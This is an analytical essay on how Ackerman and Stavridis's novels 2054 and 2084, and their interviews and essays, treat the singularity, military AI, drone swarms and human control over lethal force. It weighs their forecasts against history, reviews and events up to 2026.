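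A Goodreads reader who liked the ending gives the fullest account of it. In this account, Sarah Hunt, who died in an apparent suicide before the story begins, lives on as the singularity. She brings about peace, partly by influencing people's dreams, and remains connected with her daughter. This is one reader's summary, but the title of the book's last part, "Dreampolitik", supports it, as does Stavridis's comment to the Carnegie Council that by the end AI itself changes perceptions throughout the nation in a "very untraditional" way. If the voice in the prologue is also partly Sarah Hunt's, the killer is both human and machine, and Ackerman's phrase "who (or what)" is accurate.

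The plot therefore contains a murder that is hard to trace, a government that manufactures reality, and a technological race between states. Many AI safety researchers worry most about a system that pursues its own aims and that nobody can correct. Such a system appears in the prologue, but the governments and investors in the rest of the book mainly treat the singularity as a prize to win. In the even odder ending, a mind calms the country by entering its people's dreams. This gives it far more power over them than Slake ever had, and they have not agreed to it. Yet Stavridis describes *2054* as the more hopeful of the first two books.

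### The singularity according to Kurzweil

In the novel and in the authors' interviews, the singularity is the merging of human biology with machine intelligence. Ackerman describes it as the moment when molecules and microchips become almost indistinguishable. The investor Sandy Chowdhury's daughter uses nearly the same words when she tries to persuade him to have a chip put in his wrist that would project a screen onto his retina. He refuses, although he already has an implant that releases serotonin into his blood.

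The idea comes from Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, but in his account AI that improves itself comes first. Adam Becker explains the argument in *Machines of Loving Grace*, a critical chapter of his book *More Everything Forever* (2025). Kurzweil believes that technology improves exponentially because each generation of tools makes the next one easier to build. He predicts that by 2029 an AI will be able to do everything a human can. That AI will then design a better one, which will design a better one still, each faster than the last. To avoid falling hopelessly behind, he argues, people will have to join their brains to the machines, and by 2045 this will multiply their intelligence a billion times.

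Self-improving AI is the older idea. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good, who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the war, argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge popularized the word "singularity" for this in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), where he warned that the human era would end shortly after the creation of superhuman intelligence.

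Ackerman and Stavridis borrow Good's phrase but leave out most of his worry about control, which is why they can treat the singularity as a race like the one for the atomic bomb. If a country's own people become the superintelligence, the first country to do this wins. But if a separate machine surpasses everyone, the country that built it may lose as badly as its rivals, so a sensible government would have more reason to slow down. This second possibility is not entirely absent from the novel, since one Goodreads reviewer describes its heroes as conspirators who try to obstruct progress.

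Sarah Hunt's survival follows Kurzweil's ideas fairly closely. According to Becker, Kurzweil's interest in the subject began with the death of his father in 1970. He has kept 50 boxes of his father's belongings and expects an AI to rebuild the man from them, DNA from the grave, and the memories of people who knew him. He thinks of a person as a "mind file" that has no backup. Becker objects that nobody knows how to collect memories from a living brain, let alone build a convincing copy of a dead man.

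Forecasts of the singularity have a poor record. Good expected a computer that could design a better computer by 1978, at a cost of about $500 million, and Vinge expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years, by 2023. Kurzweil has done better on narrower questions. In 1990 he said a computer would beat a human at chess by 2000, and one did in 1997. But he also said in 2009 that by 2024 medicine could restore him to a biological age of forty. Becker thinks Kurzweil's famous chart, in which the great events of evolution and technology arrive faster and faster, is a steady countdown to the present drawn on a logarithmic scale, and so is not evidence of exponential progress.

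Even so, the novel's timeline for AI now seems slow. Ackerman and Stavridis began it before ChatGPT made the subject popular, and dated their "Sentience" prologue 2051, six years after Kurzweil's merger. By December 2026 AI systems had settled several famous open problems in mathematics and were writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. Good's loop has therefore started, although people still direct it. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026) reports a provisional estimate by Legg, a founder of Google DeepMind, who uses the term to mean roughly an AI that can do the mental tasks people typically can. If he is right, Kurzweil's date of 2029 was about right too. The merger is much further off. Brain implants let some paralyzed people control a computer, but that is nowhere near a billionfold gain in intelligence. Very capable AI will more likely arrive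 long before any merger, which is the situation Good and Vinge wrote about and the novel mostly skips.

### Editing a heart from a distance

To edit a gene in a living person, doctors have to get physical material into the right cells. The best-known editor, CRISPR, combines a protein that cuts or alters DNA with a guide molecule that leads it to one sequence. For sickle cell disease, doctors remove blood stem cells, edit them in a laboratory and put them back. To edit cells inside the body, they pack the editor, or the instructions for making it, into a harmless virus or a tiny droplet of fat. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated KJ Muldoon, a baby with a rare and often fatal metabolic disease, by using such droplets to deliver an editor designed for his mutation. The droplets mostly collect in the liver, the organ he needed treated, and heart muscle is harder to reach.

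The killer in *2054* seems to send only information. Researchers have engineered cells whose genes switch on in response to light, ultrasound or an electric current, but they first have to put the necessary parts into the cells. A signal could therefore trigger a gene editor that was already in Castro's body, but it could not deliver one. The novel could have used this explanation, since many of its characters carry implants. Another investor, Lily Bao, thinks remote gene editing could protect whole populations from plagues as easily as a software update, which only makes sense if everyone already has something inside them to update. The prologue, however, moves directly from computation to changes in cells, and Ackerman and Stavridis invented that step.

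They also invented the weapon's speed. Human cells take about a day to divide even in good laboratory conditions, and adult heart muscle cells hardly divide at all. A gene editor might cause a tumor or disturb the heart's rhythm, but it couldn't build a mass there instantly. A weapon that worked over several months would have been more believable and would have suited the plot almost as well.

A Goodreads reviewer called the device "handwavium" and traced it to popular misunderstandings of mRNA vaccines and nanotechnology. The criticism is a little unkind but has some merit. Those vaccines use droplets of fat like the ones that carry gene editors, but they don't edit genes, and nobody can control them remotely.

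### What reviewers thought

The main complaint in Kirkus Reviews' *2054* (2024) was that the singularity never becomes a convincing threat. Millions of lives were at stake in *2034*, but the reviewer found the stakes in the sequel "mushier" and the ending anticlimactic, and thought the prologue would put many readers off. Publishers Weekly's *2054* (2023) took nearly the opposite view, calling the results "genuinely chilling" and praising the portrait of a world facing a powerful technology that it doesn't fully understand.

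Military readers cared more about the politics. Joseph Votel, a retired general who led US Central Command, reviewed *2054* for The Cipher Brief and valued it mainly as a warning about lost trust in American institutions. Votel, who says he rarely reads fiction, thought the book's "real secret weapon" was character, meaning the qualities that lead people to do the right thing. He admires Ackerman and Stavridis and had hosted them to talk about *2034*. His review says little about whether the technology could work. Caltrider, a former Marine, called the novel a cleareyed forecast of how a second civil war might begin.

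Much of the newspaper praise now circulates as short quotations on publishers' websites, which leave out any reservations. Jake Kerridge of the Daily Telegraph wrote that the book "tells us more about the present than the future", and Penguin's *Elliot Ackerman* page shows that he meant this as a compliment, since he also praised its dry wit and its insights into people's relationship with technology. The Financial Times found the novel frighteningly plausible, according to Penguin Random House's *2054* page. The same page quotes New Scientist, but the magazine wrote only that the book "sounds thrilling", which suggests the writer had not yet read it.

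Ordinary readers were less impressed. The 3,142 ratings on Goodreads average about 3.4 out of 5, and three stars is the most common score. Several reviewers there say the novel's world hardly differs from 2024. One noticed suborbital flights alongside laptops and landlines, and another could not believe that three characters lose all communications in rural Brazil, given how many satellite networks are already in orbit or under construction. Others thought the political and singularity stories didn't belong together, and one suggested making them two books. Ackerman and Stavridis added the civil conflict late in their planning, which may be why the two stories fit together poorly.

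Some of this follows from Ackerman and Stavridis's choice, as in *2034*, to explain little of the technology. Stavridis defended it by pointing to Kazuo Ishiguro's *Klara and the Sun*, a novel about an artificial companion in a world much like ours. He said that explaining everything distracts people and invites them to object that some device won't exist by 2054. Ishiguro's example doesn't support him much, though, because *Klara and the Sun* is about what the companion understands and feels, and a reader can follow that without knowing how anyone built her. *2054* is partly a murder mystery, which is hard to enjoy if the weapon can do whatever the plot requires. Mal Warwick thought the book a good story but gave it three stars out of five, and said the vagueness about gene editing weakened it.

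### Beginner's Mind, the war planner of 2084

The AI in the third novel has a much narrower role. Beginner's Mind operates from India and plans the whole war, from strategy to tactics, for the Reparationists, the alliance of equatorial countries. Joko, an Indonesian commodore whose family died in a superstorm, commands their fleet. Zacks recounts that at a pivotal moment Joko alters a feint that Beginner's Mind has planned, because decades at sea have taught him how the enemy will interpret it. He then uses the local geography to shelter his ships from an artificial storm, one of the war's weapons of mass destruction. In the final battle, intelligence from a human source sets off a chain of events that Beginner's Mind could not have anticipated.

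Zacks concludes that human decisions still determine the outcome. He admits that, as a former intelligence officer, he was heartened to see a human source play a decisive part. The Publishers Weekly review of *2084*, by contrast, does not mention AI and calls the novel "equal parts haunting and entertaining".

Neither episode is much evidence that human judgment will keep its advantage. A feint depends on guessing what an opponent will believe, and in 2019 a program called Pluribus was already beating professionals at poker, a game full of bluffing. War has far looser rules than poker, so Joko's experience might still be useful, but machines would have had sixty-five years since then to learn from admirals. The human source is even weaker evidence, because any planner, human or machine, can be caught out by a secret. Beginner's Mind also seems strangely limited for its own world. In *2054*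 the singularity could kill a president from a distance and apparently pacify a country through its dreams, yet thirty years later the Reparationists' best planner can't work out how an enemy commander will react to a trick.

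## What Ackerman and Stavridis say about AI in interviews and essays

In interviews and essays, Ackerman and Stavridis expect far more of military AI than the mistakes of Beginner's Mind in *2084* would suggest. They made most of these comments in 2024 while promoting *2054*, when they had strong reason to make the subject sound urgent. They agree on much, but Ackerman worries more about democracy and Stavridis more about cyberattacks and China.

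### A race, and a loss of shared truth

Ackerman makes the boldest claim about winning the AI race. He told the Carnegie Council that the race in the novel is a "zero-sum game", and he told Fox News that the winning nation would "so stratospherically outpace their rivals" that it could dominate. He added that technological power might soon count for more than military or economic power. In both interviews he was talking about the singularity in *2054*, not the AI of 2024. Stavridis applies the idea to the present in *'2054' Is a Novel of the New Atomic Bomb*, where he compares the arrival of AI to the dawn of the nuclear age and expects nations to compete to outpace each other.

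Ackerman's other large worry is the loss of basic agreement about what is true, and he asked the Carnegie Council audience how a democracy can exist without it. Americans already follow very different sources of news, he said, so in his account AI would worsen an existing division. Stavridis also thinks AI can shape everyone's perceptions, but he sees a possible remedy in using AI as a fact checker that puts a stamp of approval on reports. He himself asked who would write the algorithm, but he did not explain how people who trust no common source would come to trust the same fact checker.

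When WIRED asked Stavridis what people should worry about but don't, he answered "cyber", and said AI would reshape the whole field to an extent nobody yet understands. In a Bloomberg column, he wrote that cyberattacks may be AI's most dangerous use, because armies run their logistics, targeting and intelligence over the internet. He expects superior AI, together with advances in quantum computing, to bring "overall mastery of the cyberbattlefield", which is a strong claim because defenders can use AI too.

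Neither man wants to stop AI. When a Carnegie Council host asked whether *2054* was meant as advice to avoid certain scientific paths, Stavridis compared AI to the printing press, electricity and nuclear power, which did harm but also a great deal of good. AI "is here", he said, and people have to steer it as best they can. He imagined a chip in the body that would spare people from learning Spanish or computer-aided design. Ackerman cited the myth of Pandora's box, where hope remains after the evils have escaped, and like Stavridis he did not specify in his answer who should steer AI.

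### Matching the opponent

In March 2024 NPR's Mary Louise Kelly asked both men whether the lesson of *2034*, defeating technology with no technology, also applied to AI. In WMUK's transcript, *In new novel '2054', technology is advancing*, Ackerman says he thinks it does, but he talks mostly about history rather than equipment. He says that progress is not a steady upward line, that industrialization and the nuclear bomb each set great powers competing, and that people can learn from how earlier generations adapted. Later he calls institutions the "fundamental technology" on which the United States was built, and says that in *2054* they manage to absorb the change.

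Stavridis agreed about the history but drew a different lesson from it. "In this case, you have to match your opponent's technology", he said, arguing that AI is too profound for anyone to stay out of it and hope for the best.

Both could be right, since a navy can buy AI while the country relies on its courts and elections to cope with the consequences. But Stavridis's advice is hard to reconcile with Ackerman's claim about dominance. If a country can match a new technology after a rival has it, the rival's lead is only temporary. If the first country to get it really does get so far ahead that others can't match it, Stavridis should advise getting the technology first.

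### The drone-swarm essay

In the same month, Ackerman and Stavridis published a joint essay in the Wall Street Journal that is much closer to Stavridis's answer. *Drone Swarms Are About to Change the Balance of Military Power* opens with recent attacks. On January 28, 2024, a Shahed, an Iranian drone that cost about $20,000, killed three American service members at a base in Jordan. A few days later, Ukrainian naval drones sank the *Ivanovets*, a Russian warship worth $70 million. Ackerman and Stavridis consider such drones a manageable threat when they come alone or in small numbers. They expect that to change when AI directs drones in swarms, without a human pilot for each. They compare drones to the sarissa, the 16-foot spear of Alexander the Great's soldiers, which was a simple weapon until men learned to use it in a tight phalanx.

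The argument rests on the OODA loop, a model of combat by the American fighter pilot John Boyd. Each side observes, orients, decides and acts, and the side that gets through the loop faster gains the advantage. By Ackerman and Stavridis's count, American forces had faced more than 150 drone attacks since October 7, 2023, and had completed their loop in time in all but one. Defending against hundreds of coordinated drones would require more decisions than people can make in time. In this war of "swarm versus swarm", the defenders would also need AI, and the side whose AI decided faster would win.

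Boyd's model includes speed, but he put more weight on orientation, the step where a fighter makes sense of what he sees. The one failure that Ackerman and Stavridis mention supports him. American officials first said the defenders in Jordan had mistaken the Shahed for a returning American drone, and later reports said the Shahed had flown too low for them to detect. In either case, the failure came before the defenders had a decision to make, so deciding faster would not have helped.

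The two men also worry about who will decide to use lethal force. They write that the United States insists on keeping a human in the loop, with a person approving any lethal strike by an AI system, and they ask whether its adversaries will show the same restraint. Ackerman asked in an interview with Fox News, "Who gets to decide to pull the trigger?" He wondered whether armed forces would give algorithms that authority in order to respond faster. The Fox News article also quotes Stavridis, from another interview, on the difficulty of balancing machine autonomy with human oversight.

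The essay overstates American restraint. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is looser than requiring a human to approve every strike. By 2026 American officials were themselves pushing for more autonomy. In SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, Emil Michael describes Anthropic's ethical limits as an irrational obstacle while the military wants to give swarms of armed drones more independence. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reports that Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its model Claude in fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted the leading AI companies to let it use their models for "all lawful purposes". Chinese officers can ask the same question about Americans that Ackerman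 and Stavridis ask about rivals, and each side can use its suspicion as a reason to take humans out of the decision first.

Keeping a person in the loop may also achieve less than the two men hope, since an officer who approves whatever the screen recommends slows the decision without checking it. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, argue that commanders develop their intuition through practice and lose it when they defer to a machine, a habit known as automation bias. They also warn that people who rely on the same models come to share the same blind spots.

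### What $13 billion buys

In the essay, Ackerman and Stavridis calculate that the $13 billion spent on the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford*, the most expensive warship in history, would buy 650,000 Shahed drones at $20,000 each. Only a few of them, they write, would have to hit the ship to cripple it and perhaps sink it. The $20,000 price is on the low side. LUCAS, an American copy of the Shahed, costs about $35,000, which would reduce the number to about 371,000. On the other hand, the $13 billion covers only the ship, not its aircraft or the destroyers that escort it.

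No country could launch 650,000 drones at once. Russia, which builds its own version of the Shahed, sent more than 800 drones and decoys against Ukraine on one night in September 2025, a record at the time. At that rate, Russia would need more than two years to launch 650,000.

But an attacker would need far fewer drones than that. Suppose ten hits would put the carrier out of action and its defenses shoot down 99 percent of the drones. The attacker then needs about 1,000 drones, which would cost $20 million, less than 0.2 percent of the price of the ship. The essay's argument about cost is therefore stronger than its own calculation suggests, and the carrier's real protection is something other than the cost of an attack.

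Range and speed matter most. A Shahed flies at about 185 kilometers an hour, so it takes more than five hours to cover 1,000 kilometers. A carrier moving at 30 knots can travel about 300 kilometers in that time, so a drone aimed at a fixed point would miss it. The attacker has to find the ship, track it and redirect the drones in flight, or else give each drone sensors that can recognize a carrier, which makes it more expensive. Timperlake (2025), in *How AI-Empowered Kill Webs Enhance Carrier Operations*, argues that killing a carrier requires "a validated targeting solution", and thinks AI can help the US Navy disrupt China's. The Hoover Institution's *The Surface Fleet* is less reassuring. It argues that improvements in scouting and strike weapons give serious reason to doubt the long-term future of carriers.

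Payload is another weakness, since a standard Shahed carries only about 50 kilograms of explosive. Ukraine sank the Russian cruiser *Moskva* with two missiles whose warheads were about three times as heavy, and the *Ford* is roughly eight times the size of the *Moskva*. A few Shaheds could wreck radars and parked aircraft, and might halt flights from the ship for days, but they would be very unlikely to sink it.

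Defenses can improve too. Intercontinental Exchange asked Stavridis in 2024 whether it made sense for American destroyers to fire expensive missiles at cheap Houthi drones. He said it didn't, but that the Navy had no better option yet. One such missile costs about $2 million, as much as 100 Shaheds. He expected lasers to replace the missiles soon, and until then he wanted to hit the drones on land, along with their fuel depots and supply lines. Axios' *Pentagon stares down "drone swarm" threat* reports that the general in charge of American forces in the Middle East was asking for high-powered microwave weapons, and that the Pentagon was building thousands of autonomous systems of its own.

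### The forecast against Ukraine and Iran

Wars since then have supported Ackerman and Stavridis's claims about cheap weapons better than their claims about AI. In *Ukraine and the Houthis Are Revolutionizing Naval Warfare*, Stavridis points out that Ukraine inflicted shocking losses on Russia's Black Sea fleet without an operational navy. AI-directed swarms had little to do with those losses. Human operators steered the drones that sank the *Ivanovets*, and in a column arguing that the time of battleships has passed, Stavridis credits the sinking of the *Moskva* to land-based cruise missiles and American intelligence.

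In June 2025 Ukraine hid 117 small drones in trucks, drove them close to Russian air bases and destroyed or damaged several bombers. President Zelensky said that each drone had its own pilot. The attack confirms that cheap drones can destroy expensive aircraft, but the Ukrainians relied on smuggling and surprise, and the planes were parked in the open.

The war with Iran in 2026 was a better test of fast decisions, because the American side had the AI. According to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026), the United States struck more than 13,000 targets and used AI to combine intelligence, rank targets and plan strikes. Bateman and Manson (2026), in *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine*, call it the first full-scale American AI war, though they note that key details remain hidden. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*,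 concludes that strategic air power failed yet again, even with AI, which counts against the idea that the side that decides faster wins. The Ringer's *a surprising theory about the future of war* (2026) compares the war with Russia's in Ukraine, as two cases in which an enemy with drones stalled a great power.

A weaker country can apparently survive an opponent's faster loop if it has enough cheap weapons and is willing to absorb the damage. This is only partial evidence against Ackerman and Stavridis, because they were writing about swarms fighting swarms, and that did not happen in Iran. But it counts against their broader claim that winning the AI arms race brings "a profound military advantage", at least for AI that mainly helps people choose targets.

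The carriers survived. *Is the Navy Over, and What Should We Do About It*, a 2026 opinion piece on Antiwar.com, credits the Navy with keeping them out of range. The site is not neutral about military spending, but the explanation is plausible, and it suggests a more modest version of the essay's warning. A carrier that must stay far away sends fewer aircraft over the target each day, so cheap weapons can reduce its value without hitting it.

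### Would the first country dominate?

The military historian James Lacey (2026) makes the best recent case for a decisive advantage. In *Humanity's Last Order*, he predicts that after 2030 AI will entirely control military operations, at least in the decisive early battles. He thinks a country will lose if it keeps humans in the loop, or even "on the loop", where they only supervise and can step in. If one side's AI decides in seconds and the other side waits for an officer, the slower side is always responding to a situation that has already changed. It may lose its ships and bases before it can adapt. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, Zweibelson (2026) goes further and expects that within a decade or less, AI beyond human ability will cause an "immediate and total disruption" of strategic thought.

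Lacey's argument is about speed, however, and shows that a country without such AI would be in trouble. By this argument, the first country to have it would dominate only if the others went without it for long enough.

Paul Scharre (2026), a former Army Ranger who studies military AI, argues that they won't. The United States kept a major lead in stealth and precision-guided weapons for years, but he does not expect a similar lead in drones and AI, because both are spreading to smaller states and armed groups. He regards the war with Iran as the first sign of this. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, describes one way AI spreads, called distillation, in which a developer asks a strong model many questions and trains another model on the answers. Since the Pentagon's systems depend on models that companies also release to the public, a rival can copy much of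 their ability without breaking into military systems. Distillation works less well against a model that its owner keeps secret, and the copy arrives later than the original.

The history of the atomic bomb, which Ackerman and Stavridis use as their parallel, also suggests that having a technology first does not ensure dominance. The United States was the only country with the bomb from 1945 to 1949, yet in those years the Soviet Union tightened its control of Eastern Europe and blockaded Berlin. Soviet spies inside the American project helped end the monopoly sooner than many in Washington expected.

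The pattern could break if AI improved itself so quickly that a short lead grew. Ackerman's claim depends on something like this, since he told the Carnegie Council that the winner's knowledge would grow exponentially. He offered no evidence that a rival a few months behind could not start the same process. Scharre's argument is stronger for the AI that armies have now.

### Controlling AI

In 2026 Stavridis spoke about AI with more urgency. In the Theodore Roosevelt Presidential Library's *Admiral Stavridis on NATO and the World of 2084*, he says people need to "get control on these AI agents" and had "better do it pretty damn fast", because the agents are becoming very capable very quickly. He wants the US government to help ensure that such technologies "don't go crazy" and thinks the United States should work with China to control them.

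This is a change of emphasis, not a reversal, from 2024, when Stavridis told NPR that both sides know they have to have the technology. Rivals can race and negotiate at once, as Washington and Moscow did with nuclear weapons, and he already favored talks with China and Russia about cyberwar in 2021. But his new emphasis doesn't fit Ackerman's description of a zero-sum game, in which rivals have nothing to gain by cooperating.

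Stavridis's remark about agents is the closest either man comes in these interviews to discussing AI that escapes human control. He doesn't explain how an agent might get out of control or what it might do. Ackerman's questions about the trigger concern authority that people choose to hand over. He did tell Intercontinental Exchange about Kurzweil's prediction that robots will inherit the earth but will be "our children", but he treated it more as a profound question about generations than as a danger.

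Ackerman and Stavridis returned to NPR in May 2026 to discuss *2084* and talked about migration, shifting alliances and the climate. Neither gave a new opinion on AI in KMUW's *In '2084,' authors fictionalize global threats as a real world warning* (2026), though Kelly mentioned that a longer podcast version also covers the future of warfare and the war with Iran. Both men said they had finished the trilogy optimistic about America.

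Neither man proposes a treaty, a pause in development or a particular law in these interviews or in the drone essay. Stavridis lists legal and regulatory questions about AI in combat among the challenges ahead, but does not say how he would answer them. He says only that joint control of AI would be "a really good idea". His advice on other subjects is more definite. In the Roosevelt Library interview, he wants Washington to persuade China not to attack Taiwan or claim the whole South China Sea, and he recommends renewable energy to combat global warming.
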